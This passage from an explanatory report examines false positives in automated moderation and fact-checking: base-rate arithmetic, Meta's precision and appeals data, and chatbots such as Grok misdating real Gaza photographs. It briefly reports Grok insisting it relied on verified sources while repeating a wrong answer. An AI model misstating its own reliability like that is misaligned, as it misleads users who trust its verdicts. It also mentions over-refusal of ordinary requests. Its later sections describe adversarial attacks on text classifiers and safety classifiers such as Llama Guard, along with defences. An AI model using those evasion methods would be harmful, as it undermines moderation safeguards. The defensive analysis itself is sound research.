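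One of the product's rules, which compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source, rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson warn that false flags waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker. They founded the company that sells the product, but they published both error rates and the individual verdicts, which makes this kind of calculation possible.

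In all these tests, the checker judges whether a document supports a claim, so a true claim can fail if the checker has the wrong document. Agreement between models is little protection if they have all read the same unsuitable evidence. *CAAFC* (2026) reports that three language models all judged 49 claims to be false that were labelled true, and attributes this to a mismatch between the claims and the evidence.

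Models can also avoid false positives by being cautious, but they then miss some false claims. In *LiveFact* (2026), a test on news that changes over time, frontier models missed 16.55 per cent of fake claims through caution, for instance by answering "ambiguous" even though the evidence contradicted the claim, and only 0.22 per cent through hallucination. As with ChatGPT's headlines, the error rates of a filter built on these models would depend heavily on how the platform handled uncertain verdicts.

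### A checker that caught every fake

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models whether each of 100 academic references was valid. Half were invalid, either because the work didn't exist or because the reference had serious errors. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones.

A program that called every reference invalid would catch all 50 too, without reading any of them. ERNIE's only improvement on that program was to recognise six valid references, which gave it an accuracy of 56 per cent instead of 50. When it called a reference invalid, it was right 53 per cent of the time. (The paper labels its 100 per cent score "precision", but it is recall.)

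ERNIE was nevertheless the most accurate of the 13. On average, the models accepted 30 per cent of the valid references and rejected 46 per cent of the invalid ones, even with web search switched on. Random guessing would get half of each right, so scores this low suggest a cause other than ignorance. The valid references may have been unusually hard to trace, or the researchers may have counted unusable answers as wrong. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are more useful for learning how to interpret a detection rate than for judging current models.

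Xu and colleagues examined about 2.2 million references in papers from leading computer science conferences and confirmed 739 as invalid. If ERNIE performed as it did on the test set, it would catch all 739 but also reject about 1.9 million valid references.

The researchers' own software looks up references in academic databases and on the web, and it flagged only 2,530. Sixteen people then spent about a month checking these by hand and found that 1,301 were valid and another 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. Most of this program's flags were also wrong, but there were few enough for people to correct them.

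### Authentic pictures that Grok called old or fake

Users of X often ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, whether a post is true. In the summer of 2025, it repeatedly misidentified real photographs from Gaza as coming from other wars. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced one, of a girl begging for food, to an Associated Press photographer who took it in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. Grok had identified her as a Yazidi girl in Iraq in August 2014. It placed another July 2025 photograph, which US Senator Bernie Sanders had posted, in Yemen in 2016. Users then filled the replies to both posts with Grok's answers as evidence that the photographs were misleading.

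The mistake harmed news organisations too. Grok also misidentified an Agence France-Presse (AFP) photograph of a starving child in Gaza as one from Yemen in 2016, and people accused the French newspaper Libération, which had published it, of manipulation, according to Al-Monitor (2025). Grok misidentified another AFP picture, of a nine-year-old girl in Gaza on 2 August 2025, as showing a Yemeni child in 2018. The Sun (Malaysia) reported that Grok, when challenged, replied that it relied on verified sources, and later repeated the wrong answer.

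Grok has also given wrong accounts of real videos and photographs. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the 'Unite the Kingdom' rally* reports that Grok misidentified police footage of a 2025 London rally as showing an anti-lockdown protest from September 2020. After a fire near Glasgow's main railway station in March 2026, Grok repeatedly called a genuine photograph of it AI-generated and identified a video of the same fire as showing Tel Aviv, a claim it later retracted (Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026)). The Indian fact-checking site BOOM found that Grok gave three different accounts of one real video from Minab in Iran.

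When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, shared a photograph of National Guard troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles, both Grok and ChatGPT wrongly suggested that it came from Afghanistan in 2021, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

In many of these cases the chatbot picked an earlier, well-documented event that looked similar. A model that relies on its training data can't recognise a photograph taken last week, but it may have been trained on many pictures of famine in Yemen. That would explain the pattern, although the fact-checks don't show how Grok reached its answers. DW found the origin of the begging girl's picture with an ordinary reverse image search.

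Grok seems to have made at least one error because of what it read. On 18 October 2025, the American channel MSNBC showed aerial footage of a large protest in Boston, and posts on X claimed it was from 2017. PolitiFact confirmed that the footage was real and that four local stations had broadcast similar views that day. Some posts cited a screenshot of a proposed Community Note, but an AI had written the note, nobody had approved it, and its links didn't support the claim. Some of Grok's replies repeated the claim. In a post that later disappeared from his account, Senator Ted Cruz accused Democrats of sharing an old video.

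These cases show that the error happens and that people act on it, but not how often, because fact-checkers look for striking mistakes and rarely write about correct answers. Full Fact (2026) tested models more systematically. From February 2026, it asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was already checking, and it identified 39 major errors in the first five months. It doesn't say how many answers were correct, so the trial gives no error rate either.

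In most of the 39 errors, a chatbot accepted an AI-generated picture or a false caption, the reverse of the Gaza errors. But Gemini 3.1 Pro identified real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published its correction. Google objected that the trial had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the pictures or videos themselves, so some of the errors may have come from chatbots judging images they hadn't seen.

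## How often filters are wrong in use

A large platform's filter checks so many posts that even a tiny error rate produces many mistakes. Its precision depends on the base rate b (the share of all posts that violate the rule), the detection rate d (also called recall), and the false positive rate f.

Out of N posts, bN are violating and the filter flags dbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

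precision = db / (db + f(1 − b)).

Suppose people write 10 million posts a day and 0.5 per cent of them violate the rules. A filter detects 90 per cent of the violations and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It correctly flags 45,000 of the 50,000 violating posts and wrongly flags 99,500 of the 9,950,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 45,000 / 144,500, or 31 per cent, even though it classifies about 99 per cent of all posts correctly.

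In the 2024 tests by Hartmann and colleagues, every commercial service had a false positive rate above 1 per cent, although those tests used harder texts than the average post. The filter in the example would need a rate of about 0.045 per cent to reach a precision of 91 per cent without missing more violations.

Many kinds of violation have a base rate below 0.5 per cent. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), posts that violated its rules on adult nudity and sexual activity received 0.07 to 0.08 per cent of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. This measure, called prevalence, leaves out posts that Meta removed before anyone saw them. With a base rate of 0.075 per cent, the filter in the example would have a precision of only 6 per cent.

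If manipulation doubled the false positive rate in the original example to 2 per cent, the filter would wrongly flag 199,000 posts and its precision would fall to 18 per cent. That would take a very broad attack, or a trigger as common as the words that set off Twitter's labels in 2020. Most attacks that researchers have tested are narrower. If someone got 1,000 posts by one political campaign wrongly flagged, the campaign could lose most of its audience, but the filter's precision would fall only from 31.1 to 30.9 per cent.

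### Moving the threshold

A platform can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more violations. If the totals z for harmless posts follow a bell curve, and those for violating posts follow a second curve of the same width centred 3.61 standard deviations higher, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average gives the rates in the example. The table shows the rates at other thresholds.

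| Threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless average | Violations flagged | Violations missed | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 48,800 | 1,200 | 497,500 | 9% |
| 2.33 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 99,500 | 31% |
| 3.09 | 34,900 | 15,100 | 9,950 | 78% |
| 3.72 | 22,800 | 27,200 | 995 | 96% |

Raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 spares about nine harmless posts for every extra violation missed, but the next increase spares fewer than one. The right threshold depends on how harmful a missed violation is, so a platform might reasonably accept much lower precision for death threats than for rude jokes.

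In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when it was removing millions of posts a day. That implies a precision of 80 to 90 per cent, excluding actions against large-scale spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. By the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the reduction as more than 75 per cent.

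Meta seems to have missed some violations as a result. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from between 0.06 and 0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent, which Meta attributes partly to its work on reducing mistakes. The prevalence of bullying also rose slightly, but Meta attributes that to a burst of such posts in March.

A company that removes half as many posts will make half as many mistakes, even if its filters are no more precise. Meta's removals of hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta's precision probably improved, since it had switched off its worst systems, but the number of mistakes alone can't show by how much.

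### What Meta's precision figure covers

In December 2025 Meta published its precision, the share of its removals that were correct, for the first time. Precision was more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of June 2026 the figures were about 91 and 92 per cent respectively. Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted. One removal in ten could still be wrong, because Meta removes less than 1 per cent of posts.

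The precision figure probably reflects mostly spam removals. Nightingale, a journalist at the news site The Post Millennial, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook in that quarter and more than 16.2 million on Instagram. Given the precision figures, these counts imply at least 365 million removals on Facebook and 125 million on Instagram. Meta could hardly have reached such totals without spam. In the first quarter of 2025, it acted on 366 million pieces of spam but only 5.1 million pieces of bullying and 3.4 million of hateful conduct.

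If all 3.4 million removals for hateful conduct had been wrong, the combined precision would have been less than one percentage point lower. The 91 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well Meta's filters classify hate speech or disputed claims, the subjects where wording matters most.

A sudden rise in false positives can also happen without an attack. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the number of false positives more than doubled "during a very brief period" of late 2025. Doubling the wrong removals would lower a precision of 90 per cent to 82 per cent. Meta blamed a bug but didn't say whether the faulty system judged text. There is no evidence that anyone caused the bug on purpose.

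### When the people checking disagree

To measure precision, someone has to decide which removals were correct, and these people make mistakes too. Suppose a filter's true precision is 90 per cent and the reviewers who check it misjudge 5 per cent of posts in either direction. They will confirm 95 per cent of the correct removals and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, so the measured precision will be

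0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86.

Reviewers' mistakes distort estimates more when the platform checks a random sample of all posts. In a sample of 10,000 posts from the example, 50 are violating. If reviewers identify all 50 but also misjudge 1 per cent of the harmless posts, they will count about 150 violations and estimate the base rate at three times its true value.

Meta reported that the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose by about half in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta thinks this happened because it had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which altered how they labelled the sample. There was no known change in what people posted.

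Meta has since started using AI to measure prevalence. This should make the labels more consistent, but the measuring model may make the same errors as the model that enforces the rules. If both misclassify a reclaimed slur as an insult, the wrong removal will count as correct.

### When the rule changes

On 8 February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made or manufactured. It stopped on 26 May, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin" of the disease and advice from public health experts. Both dates come from *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a page that Facebook kept updating.

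A filter that flagged such a claim was therefore right on 25 May and wrong on 27 May, although neither the post nor the program had changed. An auditor who checked old removals would get opposite results depending on which version of the rule they applied. Facebook had decided that the evidence no longer justified removing the claim, not that the claim was true. A removal in March 2021 was correct under the rule at the time, but whether the claim was false remained an open question.

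An abandoned rule can also continue to have effects. While the ban was in force, Facebook could remove whole accounts, Pages and groups for repeatedly sharing banned claims. If a company trains a classifier on labels from that period without revising them, it teaches the classifier the old rule.

A single mistaken fact-checking article could also produce thousands of false positives. In April 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 50 million posts based on some 7,500 fact-checking articles, or roughly 6,700 posts per article. Rosen reports that in March 2020, 95 per cent of the time, people who saw a warning did not go on to view the post, so a wrongly labelled post would probably have lost most of its audience.

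### What appeals reveal

Outsiders often use appeals to estimate how many removals are wrong. Davy reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that Meta's actions against adult nudity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in one quarter of late 2024. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was removing more harmless posts than before, but not how many more, because most people whose posts are removed may never appeal, and some groups appeal much less than others.

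Suppose a filter removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 20 per cent of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 5 per cent of the others do, the platform receives 65 appeals. If it decides them all correctly, it restores 20 posts. It could then truthfully report that it had reversed 2 per cent of its removals, or that 31 per cent of appeals succeeded, although the real error rate is 10 per cent. If the wrongly treated users appealed only as often as the others, the success rate would drop to 10 per cent with no change in the filter.

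### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The choice between these figures matters in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation. According to the European Commission, the reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation systems. A standard template has applied since July 2025. The Commission says in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that the common format and categories will make platforms easier to compare.

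The template standardises the format of the reports, but Davy points out that it doesn't specify how companies should define the measures. One company could count as errors only the decisions it reversed on appeal, while another could have people check a random sample of decisions. In the example above, the first would report an error rate of 2 per cent and the second 10 per cent for the same filter. Davy calls the accuracy figures that companies have supplied so far "essentially meaningless".

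He also argues that Meta does not publish its precision. That claim has been out of date since December 2025, but his larger complaint still applies, because Meta publishes its figure voluntarily and the law does not require other companies to publish a comparable one. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that it publish both precision and recall. Precision alone is easy to improve by removing only the most obvious violations.

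An outsider can't easily calculate a better figure from the public data. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first standardised reports from eight platforms with 630 million records in the DSA's public database, where platforms must explain each moderation decision. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. X submitted almost no records for the first 56 days of the period. Its median delay was 30.9 days, and TikTok's was 17.6 days.

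The records describe each decision but don't identify the post, so nobody can reread the text and judge whether the decision was a false positive. It can also be unclear which decisions were automated. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier research in which Facebook, Instagram and X reported extensive fully automated moderation, but the platforms' records in the database described the same kind of action as not fully automated. In Facebook's DSA report for the first half of 2025, Meta (2025) says that some figures could not be limited to Facebook.

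### Arabic posts

Internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, include an error rate for Arabic. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 per cent of the time. But *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story about the same disclosures published by MPR News, attributes the 77 per cent error rate to human moderators.

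It is also unclear what the figure is a percentage of. Taken literally, the EFF's wording means the algorithms deleted 77 of every 100 nonviolent Arabic posts, which can't be right for Facebook's third most common language. More plausibly, 77 of every 100 posts flagged as terrorist content were harmless, which is a precision of 23 per cent. With the base rate and detection rate from the first example, a false positive rate of only 1.5 per cent would produce that precision.

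Other evidence points to frequent mistakes with Arabic posts. According to the leaked documents, Facebook had erred in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. The University of Edinburgh's *Deleted posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* describes a study of 448 deleted Arabic posts about the 2021 conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, in which researchers judged that more than half should have stayed up. The first figure covers only appealed takedowns and the second only one conflict, so neither confirms the 77 per cent. A report by the consultancy BSR, described in The Intercept (2022), found that Meta had deleted Arabic posts about that conflict at a disproportionately high rate. Frequent violations could also produce a high deletion rate, but the Edinburgh study makes them less likely to be the whole explanation.

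The documents list several causes. The moderators were mostly Moroccan, had to judge about 30 dialects, and sometimes relied on Google Translate. Excessive reliance on AI filters also led to "a lot of false positives", according to one document.

Some removals may have resulted from Facebook's policy itself, which allowed it to take down posts merely for mentioning an organisation on its list of dangerous groups. The list included Hamas, the ruling party in Gaza. Facebook could therefore consider it correct to remove a news report that named Hamas, while the report's author would consider the removal a false positive.

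Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa, which refers to the mosque in Jerusalem, and later said it had confused the mosque with a terrorist group. Nobody has shown that an outsider caused this. In other cases in the region, outsiders deliberately pressed platforms to remove posts. Supporters of Syria's then president, Bashar al-Assad, reported dissidents' posts in large numbers, and Israeli agencies sent Facebook thousands of takedown orders. The 77 per cent figure doesn't separate removals caused by such pressure from ordinary errors.

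Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2018 that AI had flagged 99 per cent of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content the company removed, and had done so before anyone saw it, according to an EFF history of automated moderation. That is the share of removals that began with AI. Such figures don't measure how many of the AI's flags were wrong or how much terrorist content it missed.

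### Wrongful account bans in 2026

In March 2026, Meta told Camille Hanson that it would delete the Facebook and Instagram accounts of the English-teaching business she runs with her husband, accusing them of fraud and deception. The accounts had nearly a million followers. She appealed, but a week later Meta refused and told her she couldn't request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises this and other cases from the New York Times. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let people review appeals, though signing it doesn't show that someone was wrongly banned.

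Nobody has shown that Hanson's case involved manipulation or a text classifier's mistake. An accusation of fraud can be based on payments, login patterns or links between accounts, as well as on what somebody writes.

Athenia Rodney's case did involve an attack. Hackers took over the accounts of JuneteenthNY, which she runs, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, the filter may have classified it correctly, and Meta's error was to hold Rodney responsible for it. Nothing reported about the case suggests that text was the problem. Rodney sent Meta identity documents and contacted its staff, without success until the Times intervened.

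Meta's spokesman said that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, the cases are not evidence against Meta's newer AI. They do suggest that Meta's appeals process was failing to correct mistakes, so the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many mistakes there were.

### Political accounts in the autumn of 2026

*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes three cases in which Meta restricted a political account or group of accounts and blamed its systems for the restriction.

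The first involved Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election against Flávio Bolsonaro. On 10 October his campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting the sharing of some of his posts and favouring his opponent. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had admitted in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. The court told Meta to treat the two men equally or face a fine of about $98,000 a day. Meta denied treating them unequally, blamed technical errors, and promised that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

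In the campaign's best-documented example, Meta's translation software turned "Flávio, future prisoner!!" into "Flávio future president!!". This error need not have involved a classifier, and it would affect moderation only if a filter used the translation. The cause of the sharing restrictions is less clear. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined Meta's explanation. But Bolsonaro's campaign also complained of unfair treatment. No one has shown that Meta or outsiders engaged in deliberate manipulation, or that a text classifier caused the restrictions.

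The second case was the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition. Meta suspended it for about 90 minutes on 17 October, at the height of a national day of action meant to encourage early voting. Meta's vice president of communications first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts. Both explanations concern the account's behaviour, so text classification was probably not at fault. There is no evidence that an opponent triggered the suspension on purpose. However, opponents can exploit a system that reacts to unusual activity, as the fake followers sent to Serbian journalists' accounts showed.

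Meta also blamed its automation for wrongly taking down the page of a Senate candidate in Florida. That explanation is too general to show that a text classifier was the cause, and it is not evidence of manipulation.

Accounts that post often can expect some errors even if nobody targets them. Nightingale's totals imply about 53 million wrong removals in a quarter. Meta says people posted hundreds of billions of items in that time, so the chance of a wrong removal was at most about 0.026 per cent per item. At 0.02 per cent, a campaign that posted 1,500 times would have a 26 per cent chance of losing at least one harmless post. This assumes that the mistakes were independent and that the campaign's posts were no more likely than average to trigger a filter, though political posts probably are. Single incidents are therefore weak evidence of bias. Comparing error rates on similar posts by rival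 candidates would give better evidence, and Meta has the data to do this.

### Meta's employees and Meta's tests

Wallace reports in Fortune, citing the Financial Times, that by June 2026 language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta. Meta wants to automate at least 90 per cent of the work in some categories by the end of the year.

In November 2026, several Meta employees told the Guardian that the new moderation systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts they shouldn't. They also said that some teams had shrunk by a third or a half, which made mistakes harder to correct (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Staff had already made similar complaints to the Financial Times, including that the models had blocked or hidden harmless content, according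 to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

In reply, Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people when acting against content that broke its rules, and found 10 per cent more actual violations. Meta had given the same percentages in July, so they may not reflect how the systems performed in the autumn.

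Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 violating and 100 harmless. If "mistakes" means only wrong removals, these percentages imply that the AI would remove 990 violating posts and 87 harmless ones, a modest improvement in precision from 90 to 92 per cent. If "mistakes" also includes missed violations, the number of wrong removals could have risen. And if the AI reviews 50 per cent more posts than people did because it is cheaper, the 87 wrong removals would become about 130.

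The employees and Meta could also both be right. Suppose that 90 of the 100 human mistakes were in widely used languages and 10 in less common ones. If the AI made 67 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second, it would make 13 per cent fewer overall but twice as many in the less common languages.

Meta's announcements suggest that performance varies a lot. Meta (2026) reported in March that one early system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60 per cent lower. If the average improvement is only 13 per cent, other areas must have done much less well, unless Meta measured the two figures in different ways. Meta also said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, but that doesn't mean they are accurate in all of those languages.

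The training data could contribute to uneven results. According to heise, Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. A community that rarely appeals will have few of its wrongly removed posts in that data.

The employees see the cases that go wrong, but they also have reason to fear for their jobs. Meta has reason to choose tests that make its AI moderation look good. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the company expects to save billions of dollars a year, although Meta disputes that cost is the motive. Neither side has published data that would let an outsider check its account.

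To settle the dispute, Meta could draw a random sample of live posts and have both the AI and human reviewers judge each one. Independent specialists who know the language would then decide who was right, without knowing which verdict came from the AI. The sample would have to include posts that neither flagged, or missed violations wouldn't be found. Meta would also need to publish wrong removals and missed violations for each language and policy, along with the number of posts each system reviews.

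If people are wrong in 10 per cent of their removals and the AI in 8.7 per cent, such a test would need about 7,900 removals by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This assumes separate samples and the usual 5 per cent significance level. Having both judge the same posts would reduce the number. Meta could easily find enough removals in English or Spanish, but it might not have enough for some policies in less common languages.

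## Defences and tests

Most published defences aim to stop evasion, and some do so by making a classifier flag more text. These defences can reduce evasion while wrongly flagging more harmless text.

### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, engineers attack their own classifier and then train it on the altered texts with the correct labels. The training looks for the parameters θ that solve

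min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in A(x) of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ],

where x is a training text, y is its correct label, and A(x) is the set of altered versions an attacker might use. The inner maximum picks the version the classifier handles worst. The outer minimum adjusts the classifier to handle that version better.

No program can search every possible rewording of a sentence, so engineers replace A(x) with the output of attacks they already know. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes two such substitutes: slightly shifting the numbers that represent a text, and paraphrasing the text with a language model. The classifier learns to withstand the attacks used in its training and any others that change text in a similar way.

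Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, measured how far this protection extends. They trained a BERT spam filter on text messages with inserted or invisible characters. The filter came within 2.3 percentage points of one trained on every attack when tested against five other visible changes, such as extra spaces and swapped letters. It caught 79.7 per cent of spam containing letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, compared with 41.3 per cent without adversarial training and 99.5 per cent for the filter trained on every attack.

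*Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports a similar limit. Training on one kind of inserted text protected almost as well against another kind, lowering that attack's success rate of 21.3 per cent by about 20 percentage points. But training on character noise lowered the same rate by only 5.8 points.

Salman and colleagues altered only spam, so their training data contained no deliberately altered messages labelled "harmless". Their filter's false positive rate rose from 0.30 to 0.82 per cent. If 5 per cent of messages are spam, this increase, which they call marginal, lowers precision from about 95 to 86 per cent. To protect against false-positive attacks, the training data must also include altered harmless messages. Even then, the filter may just learn to recognise the attack program's style, as Tong and colleagues suspected of a detector they had retrained on misleading comments.

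### Training on matched pairs

Training on balanced or counterfactual data is meant to keep classifiers from relying on the shortcuts that cause many false positives and that many attacks exploit. A counterfactual pair is two similar texts with opposite labels, such as "masks are dangerous" and "it is a myth that masks are dangerous".

The training rule for logistic regression shows why pairs help. If the false claim scores s₁ and the correction scores s₀, the weight of a word that appears once in both changes by

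η × [(1 − s₁) + (0 − s₀)] = η × (1 − s₁ − s₀).

If both texts score 0.8, the weight of "masks" falls by 0.6η. The weight of "myth", which appears only in the correction, falls by 0.8η. Without the correction in the training data, the weight of "masks" would have risen by 0.2η and the weight of "myth" would not have changed.

Harmless examples alone could teach a classifier to let too much through. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), a paper on misleading web content, therefore uses a language model to write both harmless summaries that look misleading and misleading summaries that look harmless. Each summary's label comes from the instruction given to the model, so if the model writes the wrong kind of summary, the label is wrong.

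In Jigsaw's experiment, balancing reduced the uneven treatment of group words with almost no loss of ranking quality. In Xue's experiments, matched examples prevented most refusals of ordinary requests but increased the number of harmful requests that got through. The method also requires engineers to know which shortcut to balance, and it does little against a planted comment that makes a false but relevant claim.

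### Voting over altered copies

Another defence makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one, and takes the most common verdict. *CluCERT* (2025) defines the resulting classifier as

g(w) = the category c with the highest P[f(T(w)) = c],

where f is the original classifier and T(w) is a copy of text w with some words replaced by similar ones.

Suppose a filter flags a tweet only if it contains both "oxygen" and "frequency", and the program has a 40 per cent chance of replacing each word. Both words remain in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of copies. Out of 11 copies of a harmless tweet about scuba diving, the filter would typically flag four and pass seven, so the tweet passes by majority vote. The filter would still flag most of the copies about 17 per cent of the time, but less than 1 per cent of the time with 101 copies.

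A single trigger word would remain in 60 per cent of copies and usually determine the vote. Replacing more words would prevent this, but it would also remove the words that reveal real violations. When Zhang and colleagues tried random changes with Llama Guard, it missed most harmful requests.

### Averaging over rewrites and classifiers

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) proposed replacing random changes with whole rewrites. A language model rewords each post several times without changing its meaning, and the system averages the classifier's scores for the original and the rewrites. If a trigger phrase gives a harmless post a score of 0.9 but ten rewrites without the phrase average 0.3, the overall average is 0.35 and the post passes.

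They tested this on PHEME, the rumour collection used in the MALCOM experiments, with four attacks that change characters, words, whole sentences or a mixture of these. The table shows the success rate of the most effective attack against each defence.

| Defence | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|
| BERT alone | 75.0% |
| BERT with adversarial training | 63.4% |
| BERT with votes over random synonyms | 61.4% |
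| BERT after a language model cleans the text | 34.5% |
| BERT averaged over rewrites | 31.9% |
| Five classifiers averaged over rewrites | 19.7% |

The full system gives more weight to scores that vary less, and it adversarially trains both the five classifiers and the network that sets the weights. In a second experiment, attacks of the kinds used in its training succeeded 10.6 per cent of the time, and an unfamiliar attack 13.2 per cent. When Chai and colleagues also gave the rival defences five classifiers and several copies of each text, the unfamiliar attack succeeded 15.1 per cent of the time against the best of them. Most of the protection therefore probably comes from combining many scores, not from how the system weights them.

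The paper concentrates on evasion, but its published averages also imply a false-positive rate. Under the familiar attacks, the full system wrongly flagged about 14 per cent of non-rumour posts and missed about 15 per cent of rumours. Under the unfamiliar attack, it wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of non-rumour posts and missed about 19 per cent of rumours.

Chai and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the simpler version with one classifier,

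P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / [(N + 1)δ²],

where N is the number of rewrites, σ² is the variance of the scores, and δ is the distance between the expected score and the threshold. The proof assumes that the errors on different rewrites are independent and that the expected score is on the correct side of the threshold. The second assumption fails for a post that a classifier flags because of its subject. If "vaccines do not cause autism" scores 0.8 however someone words it, averaging ten versions still gives 0.8. Rewriting would also preserve the false claim in a planted comment. And the system is expensive, since ten rewrites and five classifiers mean 55 scores for every post.

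### How many classifiers must agree

When a platform combines classifiers by vote instead of averaging their scores, it has to decide how many votes are needed to flag an item. Salman and colleagues compared three rules for a group of three spam filters.

| Flag the message if | Ordinary spam caught | Spam with look-alike letters caught |
|---|---|---|
| One filter flags it | 99.7% | 83.4% |
| Two filters flag it | 99.2% | 45.4% |
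| All three flag it | 90.8% | 18.4% |

They favour the first rule for resisting attacks but acknowledge that it increases false positives. The three filters had separate false positive rates of 0.30, 0.34 and 2.90 per cent, so the combined rate under the first rule must lie between 2.9 and 3.5 per cent, about ten times the rate of the best filter alone.

When a platform combines several filters, acting on a post that any one of them flags is the best rule for resisting evasion. It is also the easiest rule for a false-positive attacker to exploit, since the attacker has to fool only one filter. A platform could reduce this problem by sending a post to review when one filter flags it and removing it automatically only when all of them do.

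### Switching off part of the network

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, searched classifiers for the components that attacks exploit. The related transformers BERT and RoBERTa each have 144 attention heads, which pass information between tokens. The researchers switched off one head at a time and checked whether the classifier then correctly labelled texts that a white-box attack had made it misclassify.

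Switching off a single attention head in RoBERTa corrected 70.4 per cent of these errors on Jigsaw's collection of comments, but at most about 24 per cent on the machine-written sentences in ToxiGen. Adding attacked examples to the training data worked better on ToxiGen, giving 58.9 per cent accuracy on attacked texts, compared with 29.8 per cent for switching off two heads.

Switching off two heads lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on Jigsaw only slightly, from 94.5 to 93.9 per cent, but only 7.9 per cent of the test comments were toxic. When the researchers varied that share, the loss of accuracy grew from 1.7 points with 10 per cent toxic comments to 36.9 points with 90 per cent. These two losses imply that the share of toxic comments RoBERTa missed rose by about 41 percentage points, while the share of harmless comments it wrongly flagged fell by about 3 points.

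The attack produced mostly false positives. The researchers attacked 7,400 Jigsaw comments, of which 583 were toxic, and BERT misclassified 5,026 of the altered versions. At least 4,443 of these must have been harmless comments labelled toxic, or 65 per cent of all the harmless ones, although BERT may have flagged a few hundred of them before the attack. In one of the paper's examples, changing "USA" to "us" got a remark about the absurdities of the immigration system labelled toxic. Switching off heads probably corrected such errors by making the classifier less likely to label anything toxic, much as a higher threshold would.

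### Detectors for tampered text

A platform can also run a second program that looks for signs of tampering and alerts a moderator. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, tested three such detectors:

- FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and raises an alarm if the classifier's confidence drops by more than 0.05.
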